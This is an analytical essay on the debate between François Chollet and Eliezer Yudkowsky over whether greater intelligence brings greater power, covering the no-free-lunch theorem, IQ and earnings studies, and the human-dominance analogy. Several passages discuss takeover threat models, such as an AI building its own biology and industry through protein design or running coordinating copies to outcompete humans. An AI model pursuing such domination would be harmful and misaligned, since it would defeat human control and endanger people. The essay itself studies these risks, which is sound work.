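# Chollet's claim that intelligence is not a superpower, and the replies from human dominance over other species

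## What Chollet claimed and how his critics answered

People who study artificial intelligence have long disagreed about whether a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far more powerful. Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and learn new tasks. Power means the ability to change one's surroundings and get one's way, including against the wishes of others. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the worry about it depends on a link between intelligence and power, because a machine that could outthink everybody but had little power would not be much of a threat.

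The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has spent most of his career arguing that this could happen and would probably go badly for people. In 1998 he coined the term "seed AI" for the machine that would start the process. François Chollet, who wrote the popular neural network library Keras and joined Google in 2015, published an essay in November 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which also circulated as "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that believers in the explosion wrongly treat intelligence as "a kind of superpower".

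### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky's reply, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes enough of the essay to show its argument. Chollet argues that his opponents misunderstand intelligence when they picture a "brain in jar" that engineers could keep making smarter while everything around it stayed the same. He holds that intelligence is situational and exists only in relation to a body, an environment, a culture and a set of problems. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would last more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a moving head. He adds that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence and cannot pick up language later. He also concludes from a theorem that general intelligence does not exist.

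Chollet then argues that most human intelligence lies outside human heads, in books, computers, mathematics, institutions and other people. He calls this externalized intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a brain as good as a modern one but far less for it to work with. That person would have learned one language of perhaps 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.

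Chollet infers from this that the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck (the slowest necessary part of a process, which limits the gain from speeding up the other parts) in what people can do. He compares this to a factory line, where a faster conveyor belt does not raise output by itself. He argues that an AI with a superhuman brain, put in a human body in the modern world, would likely achieve no more than a smart contemporary person. If it could achieve more, he says, people with very high IQs would already be doing extraordinary things, and he thinks they are not. He concludes that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power".

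The qualifiers "on its own" and "proportionally" in that sentence matter. On a weak reading, Chollet is saying that a mind also needs materials, information and other people, which hardly anybody denies. On a strong reading, no increase in brainpower would produce a matching increase in power, because a mind's surroundings would always limit what it could do. The essay's conclusion depends on the strong reading, but most of its examples support the weak one.

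In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet described science as a problem-solving system that is already superhuman and runs on a network of brains, books, computers and institutions. On this view, great intelligence does bring great power, and civilization has both. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a single artificial system could come to have the intelligence and power that civilization now has.

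### Three claims that the debate merges

People who doubt the danger of superintelligence may think that nobody can build one quickly, that it would not gain great power once built, or that it could gain power but would not seek it. These claims are independent. A superintelligence might take two centuries to build and still dominate everything around it, or appear overnight and gain no power beyond its data center.

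The stated subject of Chollet's essay is how fast AI could improve, but its argument depends on a claim about how much intelligence can achieve. He argues that better brains will not rapidly produce still better brains, because brains were never what held research back. The passages that Yudkowsky quotes contain no argument about what an AI would want. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) separated the fear that AI will build ever better AI and leave people behind from the fear that it will then treat people about as kindly as people treated the Neanderthals. That division covers speed and motive but leaves out the subject here, which is whether being smarter makes one able to do as one likes.

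Whether intelligence brings power is best not settled by definition. Many AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts giving this definition in a 2026 conversation and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. That definition makes "intelligence brings power" true but uninformative. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems and learn new tasks makes it a claim that evidence could support or refute.

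### The no free lunch theorem

Chollet's abstract argument rests on the no free lunch theorem, the result that no problem-solving method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose the task is to forecast coin flips, and all 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips are equally likely. Whatever the first nine flips were, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails, so every method of forecasting the tenth flip is right half the time, however clever it is. The same is true of every earlier flip.

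Chollet concluded that a problem-solving method makes sense only with respect to a specific problem. He held that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. The argument persuaded some readers. One wrote in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that they had once thought a perfect all-purpose optimization method would be among the great achievements of the century, but had now learned that it could not exist.

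In *Quickies*, a blog post from early December 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial, since it only rules out beating brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that using it to derive limits on AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky made the same objection in more detail. The theorem assumes that every possible sequence is equally likely, which would make for a very strange world. A coin there could come up heads a thousand times in a row and the next flip would still be 50-50, because past flips would give no evidence about future ones. Our universe has regular patterns. Electrons have the same charge today as yesterday, and the same charge on the Moon as on Earth, which is part of why people could function there.

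To show what regularity makes possible, Yudkowsky used an old formula called Laplace's rule of succession. Imagine a coin with some fixed but unknown tendency to land heads, anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the outset. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect from the first flip, but Laplace's rule will be around 3/4 within a dozen flips and close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred. If the coin instead lands heads 7 percent of the time, the fixed forecaster is always wrong, while the forecasts from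 Laplace's rule settle near 0.07 without anyone building in the bias beforehand.

This flexibility reduces predictive accuracy very little. Let C be the number of different sequences of n flips that contain exactly M heads. Laplace's rule gives each of those sequences a probability of 1/((n + 1) × C). A forecaster who knows the coin's true bias also gives them equal probabilities, each at most 1/C because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So knowing the bias in advance multiplies the probability given to the whole sequence by at most n + 1. For a thousand flips, that is a factor of 1,001 spread over a thousand forecasts, slightly less than the odds against calling ten fair flips correctly. The bound also holds for a fair coin, which has no bias to find.

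Laplace's rule also misses patterns in the order of the flips. If they repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule will converge on a probability of 1/3 for heads at every flip, though any person watching would see the pattern and predict each flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above the person. This idealized method considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No real machine could run it, but the ordering still makes sense because the fixed guess of 0.73 does well in one kind of environment, Laplace's rule in many, a human in many more, and Solomonoff induction in even more.

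This refutes the step from the theorem to the conclusion that no method is more general than another. Chollet seems to have accepted this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper on how to define and test for intelligence, he noted that the theorem assumes a uniform spread over all problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe do not fit this assumption. He still argued that human intelligence is specialized, but he based the argument on evidence about humans. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and cannot do it in four. He concluded that general intelligence is a spectrum, not something a system either has or lacks.

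That is hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's ordering of forecasters. Yudkowsky had also written that humans are not absolutely general, and Chollet allows in his paper that engineers might one day build systems that generalize better than people do. The two men ended up much closer on this theoretical question than the tone of their exchange suggests, but the question does not settle how much power intelligence gives.

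### Data, tools and opportunity

The coin example is consistent with Chollet's point that a mind needs data about its surroundings and a chance to act on what it learns. Laplace's rule gives 50-50 odds until somebody flips the coin, and a good estimate takes a couple of hundred flips. Yudkowsky agrees that some experience is necessary, but disputes that this means a mind needs so much that it slows everything down. He sees no reason why an AI would need three decades to learn to use a new body when three days might be enough. People at a console have learned to drive cars and fly planes, though nothing in their evolution prepared them for either.

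He makes the same argument about children who grow up without human company. The part of the brain that handles vision also develops badly in an animal that never sees light, but nobody concludes that the machinery of sight is stored in the light. Light was always present, as were other people, so evolution never had to produce eyes or minds that could develop without them. Engineers may still be able to build what evolution had no reason to. His example from AI was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go to a superhuman level in three days without studying human games.

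All this shows that Chollet had not established that intelligence requires a lot of experience, but it does not show that little is enough. Coin flips and games of Go are quick and free, but finding out whether a drug works in people takes years, and each attempt to win over a foreign government changes the situation for the next one. How much data a very capable mind would need for such problems is an empirical question, and neither man had figures for it.

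On externalized intelligence, Yudkowsky questioned why Chollet's argument used the word "individual". He argued that, from outside, it makes no difference whether a machine is one agent or a hundred, so long as it behaves coherently. He also saw no reason why an AI with a fast, permanent connection to its own tools should have the limits of people who have to read and talk. He pointed out that groups of people combine their brainpower badly. Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. This is good evidence that a crowd of brains can be worth less than one very good one. It is weaker evidence against Chollet than it looks, because Kasparov won with the help of externalized intelligence, in the form of the centuries of recorded chess he had grown up on.

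Chollet and Yudkowsky come nearest to disagreeing about power itself on the question of bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answers that smart agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in the year 1200 for lack of wheat. He gives the example of an AI that could work out which proteins would produce any given molecular machine. It could then build its own biology, and from there its own industry, and would no longer depend on most of what the human economy produces. If that is possible, the environment would not limit the AI in the way Chollet claims. But the scenario assumes that design is the hard part, and that somebody's laboratory will make and test the first molecules. Chollet could reply that laboratories are part of what he meant by the environment.

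Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would remain. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could not run new physics or biology experiments, progress might speed up 50 times rather than 1,000. So even if Chollet is right that the surroundings absorb most of the gain from a better brain, the remaining gain may still be enormous.

### The exchange from 2017 to 2023

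Aaronson's blog post was among the first prominent responses. Besides dismissing the theorem, he said the essay contained some valuable critiques but came nowhere near computer scientists' standard for calling something impossible. He found Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who forecasts an intelligence explosion.

Chollet was unimpressed by most of his critics. He asked on Twitter whether meeting only "braindead arguments and insults" meant that he was right or merely reflected the kind of people who argue online. A little earlier he had tweeted, "Don't be overly attached to your views; some of them are probably incorrect." Yudkowsky opened his line-by-line reply of 6 December 2017 with both tweets and wrote that Chollet deserved better opposition than he had been getting. He set out only to test whether Chollet's arguments were valid,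 not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. His best-known retort, that "superpower" is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, is the start of a positive argument about power, but he did not develop it very far.

Three days later Barak took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that individuals who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. But he disagreed about science, which he thought accelerates because each advance supplies tools for the next. He argued that a simulated population of average people would also speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. Barak therefore accepted much of what Chollet said about single minds but still expected more thinking to produce great power, a combination neither of the main parties defended.

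There are few dated records of what Chollet posted on Twitter about intelligence and power between 2018 and 2023. His fullest restatement from those years is in his interview with Lex Fridman, where he kept the argument but made a weaker claim. He said he was not offering a mathematical proof and was "not trying to prove anything", only questioning a dominant story. This partly answers Aaronson, who objected mainly to the word "impossibility". Chollet also made the case about opportunity more vividly than in the passages from the essay, saying that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. He also described belief in the intelligence explosion as closer to a religion than to a scientific argument, which did not bring the two sides closer together.

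The dispute resumed after Bankless released the podcast interview *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* on 20 February 2023. In it, Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the person who disagreed with him and held a coherent technical view. A commenter on LessWrong found it ludicrous to imply that Chollet, the creator of Keras, had no such view. Yudkowsky answered that he had easily refuted Chollet's ideas about no free lunch, and that it would be dishonest of him to promote Chollet as his leading opponent. The commenter conceded that Chollet's essay had not established its strong claim, but said that Yudkowsky was also much more confident than his evidence justified. Another participant, who had serious doubts about Yudkowsky's reasoning on AI, agreed with him that the no-free-lunch theorem was irrelevant.

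The accusation of overconfidence seems justified for both men, but the thread was mostly about who deserves to count as an expert. Five years on, hardly anybody in it had added to the argument about whether intelligence brings power.

### Chollet's definition of 2019

Chollet's more lasting contribution was his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks, taking into account the system's starting knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered. If two systems end up equally skilled, the one that needed less starting knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

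The definition separates intelligence from skill because engineers can give a program skill without giving it intelligence. They can write the knowledge in by hand, as with the chess computer Deep Blue, or supply huge amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. In Chollet's view, a program written to solve one kind of puzzle shows its programmer's intelligence rather than its own.

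In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue by the logician Yuri Gurevich, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but allows that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet drew a consequence from his definition in a later post, which Alex Towell quotes without a date in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. If intelligence is the rate at which a system turns experience into skill, it has an upper bound, and improving it is less like building a taller tower than like "making the ball rounder". Chollet thinks human intelligence is already fairly close to that bound. Machines may have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but in his view people can get most of that from external tools.

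Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let anyone consider them all at once. He points to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where decades of human work with supercomputers had not. He also uses the no free lunch theorem against Chollet, arguing that a mind can be close to the best possible for the problems its ancestors faced and poor at others. Whether or not the ball comparison holds, speed, memory and the ability to run many copies at once fall outside Chollet's definition, and any of them might bring power. Someone could accept the definition, agree that humans are near the upper bound, and still expect that a machine that thinks no better than a person, but much faster, would get its way.

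## Evidence from differences among people

Chollet's main evidence about power comes from very intelligent people. He argues that if the brain limited human problem-solving, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". They do neither, so he concludes that something other than the brain is the limit.

An IQ score is a person's rank on a set of mental tests, rescaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones calls the tests a rough and imperfect measure of what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence. IQ is not quite intelligence in the sense used here, but a rough measure is good enough for Chollet's argument.

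Chollet grants that a person with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than a person with an IQ of 70, but he writes that the correlation "breaks down after a certain point" (quoted in Mind Matters, *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, 2018). He sees no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 have more impact in their fields than people with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported one of 124. Chollet says roughly 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or above, and asks how many of them will solve any problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

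Chollet's remark about Einstein on the Lex Fridman Podcast offers an explanation for why most geniuses remain obscure. He thinks many very smart people today never meet a problem big enough to show what they can do. This partly undercuts his statistics, because if most geniuses never get a chance, their obscurity is poor evidence of what intelligence can achieve given the opportunity. Opportunity is also easier to give to a machine than to a person, since the machine's owner can assign it every open problem in physics on its first day.

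### Base rates

If each person with an IQ of 170 or above were 1,000 times as likely to make a great discovery as a person between 120 and 140, most great discoveries by the two groups would still come from the lower band. About 8.7 percent of people are in that band, or some 650 million when Chollet wrote. The 50,000 people he counted at 170 or above would make as many discoveries as 50 million people in the lower band, so the lower band as a whole would make about 13 times as many. More than 49,990 of the 50,000 would make none. Anybody who looked up the IQs of famous scientists would find mostly 120s and 130s, and might wrongly conclude that a higher score does not help.

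The figure of 50,000 is probably too high, because it fits a test with a standard deviation of 16, and 15 is now usual. With 15, the bell curve gives about 11,500 people, and the lower band's lead grows from 13 times to 57 times. Feynman's score of 126 is in the top 4 or 5 percent of the population and Watson's 124 is in the top 6 percent, so both are less ordinary than they look next to 170.

A list of great scientists would look almost the same whether an IQ of 170 made great work a thousand times more likely or had no effect, so it cannot support Chollet's claim. This arithmetic doesn't prove that such a score helps, either. To test the claim, researchers have to start with people who have high scores and count their later achievements.

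### What high scorers achieve

Chollet cites the psychologist Lewis Terman, who studied high-IQ children in California in the 1920s. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Do super high IQ children end up successful?* (2018), Terman picked 1,528 children with an average IQ of 151, including 77 with scores between 177 and 200, and none of them became what most people would call an unambiguous genius. If one person in a million becomes such a genius, we would expect only 0.15 of them in a group that size even if high IQ made it a hundred times more likely, so their absence would be weak evidence against such an advantage. Chollet's claim gets more support from another finding, recounted in Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*, that the men in the group who succeeded had about the same IQs as the men who did not.

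The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is a better test because it measures differences at the top more finely. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the study's plan to follow more than 5,000 gifted people for 50 years. Researchers found four of the five groups by giving the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to children of about 12 or 13. The exam is meant for much older students, so even very able children's scores did not bunch at the maximum. The fifth group is made up of selected graduate students in science and engineering.

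*Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of this and related research, reports that gifted students go on to earn doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the rate of the general population. The psychologist David Lubinski and his colleagues found that students from talent searches earned PhDs at 50 times the general rate. The figures presumably differ because the groups differed in selectivity. More important for Chollet's claim, the review reports no threshold beyond which extra aptitude stops mattering, even within the gifted groups.

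One worry is that these children also got special schooling and encouragement. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test*, which cites Lubinski's figure, says average children might do as well with the same education, but considers it more likely that gifted children gain more from it. The worry applies less to comparisons within groups of children who had all qualified as gifted.

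So Chollet seems to be wrong that ability stops mattering for achievement at an IQ of around 130. But doctorates and patents don't measure power, because a person can earn both without ever getting her way against anyone's wishes. Income and high office are closer to power, though income is still an imperfect measure of it.

### Income and office

The best evidence for a cut-off comes from Sweden, where young men used to take a compulsory cognitive test for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the scores of 59,000 men to their later wages. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Linköping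 University (2023) reported a similar result for prestige: differences in standing among doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family resources and luck. They drew on a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, and Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains how it works. Each simulated person has a fixed level of skill and goes through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled people succeed often, but they are rare, and luck can add little to a record that is already excellent. Moderately skilled people are common, and some of them have early luck that leads to further success. If half of 1,000 very skilled people reach the top, and 2 percent of 100,000 moderately skilled people do, the top holds 500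 of the first group and 2,000 of the second. Four in five people there are only moderately skilled, even though a very skilled person had 25 times the chance of getting there.

A plateau of this kind therefore does not mean that ability has stopped helping. Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by earnings and then looked at their ability, while Chollet's claim is about people sorted by ability. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, sorted Finnish men both ways, using their ability scores as conscripts and their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Men earned more at every step up the ability scale, and the increases in earnings grew slightly larger near the top. There was no plateau when the men were sorted by earnings either. The top 1 percent of earners averaged around the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

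Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare Finland with Norway, using more than 350,000 men from each country, in *Steeper at the Top* (2024). According to the abstract, posted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), top earners in both countries scored a full standard deviation above median earners, and the link between ability and earnings was steepest at the top. Nobody has a good explanation for why Sweden differs. Terviö suggested that the two countries' records might draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, or that future top earners might have tried less hard on the Swedish test, but he called the difference a mystery. The Swedish result is hard to treat as a general law when large samples from two other countries show no plateau.

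Much of the Finnish data could also support Chollet. A man at the 10th percentile of earnings who is cleverer than three quarters of the men at that level would be slightly above the median in ability among men at the 80th percentile. Bratsberg and his co-authors found that some high-scoring men earn very little, but almost no men with the lowest scores are among the top earners. High ability therefore looks more like a requirement for a very high income than a guarantee of one.

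Chief executives follow the same pattern, and they have power over people as well as money. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used military test results for nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability (roughly, useful personality traits) and height. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in personality. The researchers concluded that the traits were "necessary but not sufficient for making it to the top". According to a 2014 version of the study, heads of large companies were in the top 0.2 percent for pay, and the three traits together explained less than a quarter of their pay advantage over the population.

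*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden. In their 2016 draft, which covered municipal politicians, Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians were on average significantly smarter than the population, and better leaders. This contradicts some economic models, which predict that politics attracts less competent people because they give up less by leaving other work.

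On balance, the Swedish studies of executives and politicians favor Chollet's weaker claim, that intelligence does not bring proportional power on its own. They also count against the idea that power and intelligence have little to do with each other. None of them can compare people with IQs of 170 and 130, because very few conscripts score much above 135, roughly where the top 1 percent of a population begins.

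### Patel's argument from authority and trust

Dwarkesh Patel made a newer version of Chollet's case in a May 2026 essay. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning ability than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside such games, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government, which gives him his authority, as legitimate.

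Patel still thinks intelligence is powerful when many people have it. Drawing on Garett Jones, he argues that a person's IQ only modestly predicts their income, while a nation's average IQ strongly predicts how well the nation does, because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organize the production of things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

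The comparison between people and nations is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging over millions of people cancels out individual luck, so a correlation between national averages would usually be higher than one between individuals even if smart people did nothing for their neighbors. Wealth also pays for schooling and health care, which can raise test scores, so it probably causes some of the difference in scores between nations. But if Patel is right about nations, his argument counts against the strong reading of Chollet's claim, because more intelligence would give a society more power even though the individual inventor would not receive it.

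One reader who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast website asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and pointed out that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if charisma, ambition and appetite for risk matter too. Others argued that a machine would not face the usual trade-off between being clever and being well connected. It could talk to every voter individually, and it could copy itself and cooperate with its copies, so a single AI would already be a collective. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that thousands of copies might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, which humans manage only by working together.

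These replies accept Patel's account of where power comes from but dispute that this would hold an AI back. They are persuasive about coordination, since copies of one system have fewer reasons to distrust each other than strangers do, but less so about authority. A million copies cannot make themselves a legitimate government. They would have to persuade people to obey them or find a way to do without that obedience.

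Three years earlier, Jones had used national differences against Yudkowsky, asking why highly productive countries had not wiped out much less productive ones if a large gap in ability is so deadly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reproduced the exchange in *AI #13*, part of his weekly newsletter on AI. Yudkowsky answered that relative gaps are the wrong thing to look at, because a country stops hiring foreign drivers when it can build self-driving cars, however its people compare with the drivers. On this view, the danger comes when a superintelligence can make something that does every human job more cheaply. Mowshowitz replied that richer countries did conquer most of the world before nuclear weapons, and that Europeans displaced the native population of what is now New York with no substantial difference in IQ. His reply answers Jones well but is awkward for anybody who thinks brains are decisive,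 because the conquerors' advantage lay in technology and organization, much of which Chollet would call externalized intelligence.

### How little people differ

Yudkowsky's main objection would stand even if Chollet were right about all of these studies. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky compares people to cars of one make and model, with the same engine in slightly different sizes. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. If people are this similar, we cannot learn from the differences among them what a different engine would do. Scott Alexander described the same view in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. He wrote that he had found this really convincing when he first heard it.

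Yudkowsky supports it with an argument from genetics. If a new mental ability needed ten separate genetic parts, each carried by half the population and inherited independently, the chance of having all ten would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Each part would help only the 1 carrier in 512 who also had the other nine, so natural selection would barely favor it. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if each new part is useful alongside parts that nearly everybody already has. By the time the machinery is complete, almost the whole species has it. Einstein could have had a better-tuned version of the standard human brain, but not a complex mental organ that other people lacked.

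The genetic argument is sound, but it only limits how much human brains can differ in design, and small differences in design can still have large effects. If the students in the talent searches really earned PhDs at 50 times the normal rate, slight variations in one kind of brain are associated with very different careers. That should make us expect even larger effects from a larger change in design.

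Aaronson answered Chollet's claim about geniuses by asking, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These men solved problems that nobody else had been able to solve, though none of them took over the world. Yudkowsky argued more generally that observing John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science, should hardly change our estimate of what a much faster and larger mind could do. His reason was that even if a mind a million times faster than von Neumann's, with a brain 100 times the size, could do almost anything, von Neumann himself would be no more impressive than he actually was.

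A simple model shows why a weak correlation among people settles so little. Measure ability in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

achievement = ability + luck,

where luck has a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between ability and achievement is then 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32, and ability accounts for only a tenth of the differences in achievement. Many brilliant people in this world do worse than mediocre ones. Yet a mind 20 standard deviations above the average would get 20 units from ability alone, while only about one person in 740 gets more than 9 units from luck. If the line continued that far, such a mind would beat practically everybody.

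The line may not continue. Achievement might stop rising with ability at five standard deviations above average, for example, because experiments take time or other people refuse to cooperate. Hardly anybody alive is that far above average, so the human data would look the same, but the larger mind would gain only 5 units. IQ also has no clear meaning so far from the average, because it ranks people against other people.

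Differences among people are still some evidence about machines that resemble people. An AI somewhat cleverer than the best scientist, running as one copy at human speed and dependent on other people's goodwill, would probably get its way no more often than brilliant people do now. If the effect of intelligence had clearly flattened near the top of the human range, that would also have been some evidence for a ceiling just above it, but the Finnish and Norwegian results point the other way. For minds much larger or faster than ours, Yudkowsky's objection also weakens arguments on his own side. If it holds, neither von Neumann's limited power nor his brilliance is evidence of how powerful a superintelligence would be.

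## Evidence from human dominance over other species

People are too alike for the differences among them to show what a much larger gap in intelligence would do. The gap between humans and other animals is larger, and Yudkowsky has been arguing from it for nearly twenty years. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay on MIRI's website, he describes the history of life as a contest of shells, claws and venoms that no species ever won outright. Then a soft animal with none of these appeared, and its descendants built nuclear weapons. He describes humans as "squishy things that explode in a vacuum, leaving footprints on their moon". He complains that people associate intelligence with the savant in the film *Rain Man*, when any human being would be a better example.

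### The analogy and its two uses

The human-dominance analogy is the argument that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees and other animals. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, including power over whether chimpanzees survive.
2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be ahead of humans by at least as much as humans are ahead of chimpanzees.
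4. A gap of that size brings the same kind of power wherever it occurs.
5. So a superintelligence would have about as much power over humans as humans have over chimpanzees.

In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky mostly used the analogy as a counterexample, which requires only the first two steps. Chollet had argued that every mind is limited by its environment. Yudkowsky answered that this is also true of mice and chimpanzees, and it did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than either. Chollet had also argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, but the same argument would prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. When Chollet remarked that software is only one cog in an economy, Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary skeptic who calls the chimpanzee one cog in an ecology and sees no reason to expect a "superchimp" whose economy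 could outgrow the supply of chimpanzee food.

These replies work. If an argument about minds in general leads to a false conclusion about humans, the argument contains a mistake. But Chollet's conclusion could still be true for some reason that applies only to minds more intelligent than ours.

The analogy is also used to predict that superintelligence would dominate us, and that prediction depends on all five steps. Yudkowsky illustrates such dominance with an air conditioner. A person in 1517 who saw its design could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody yet knew. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is similar but much larger, so a superintelligence might beat us by methods that we would not recognize as methods. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017. They lacked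 five centuries of accumulated knowledge and tools, so the air conditioner is really an example of what externalized intelligence can do.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued separately in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. This objection concerns motive rather than power, and it offers limited comfort because humans have wiped out many species they had no wish to dominate, often just by clearing land.

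### One case or many

The LessWrong contributor gjm looked for further cases in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* (2023). Chimpanzees are smarter than the leopards and lions they live alongside, but they do not rule over these predators, which kill chimpanzees fairly often. gjm also knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it or wipes out the animals that threaten it. gjm concluded that humans are on the far side of some qualitative divide, and that being smarter matters enormously between species on opposite sides of the divide but not much between those on the same side. Another divide might separate us from future AI, but gjm had seen no good reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that it will.

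This doesn't affect the counterexample, but it weakens the prediction, because only one instance now supports the rule that a large gap in intelligence brings dominance. However, the leopards are weaker evidence for a threshold than they seem. A leopard has claws, speed and the cover of darkness, and a modest advantage in intelligence might be real but too small to make up for them, just as luck can hide the effect of ability on people's careers. The evidence from leopards is what we would expect if there were a threshold, but also if power rose steadily with intelligence and depended on other things as well.

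The people who replied to gjm disagreed about what the human threshold had been. One thought it was the ability to make better weapons than other animals are born with, for which a bow and arrow would be enough. Another proposed shelter and food storage, and several chose the accumulation of knowledge. The answer matters for the prediction because, if weapons were the threshold, humans have already crossed it, and an AI could not gain the same advantage by crossing it again. One commenter suggested that the next threshold might be the ability to live indefinitely and make copies of oneself. The possibility of another threshold above us is a fair reply to gjm, but it is only a possibility. No chimpanzee could have foreseen writing, so our failure to identify another threshold isn't strong evidence against one.

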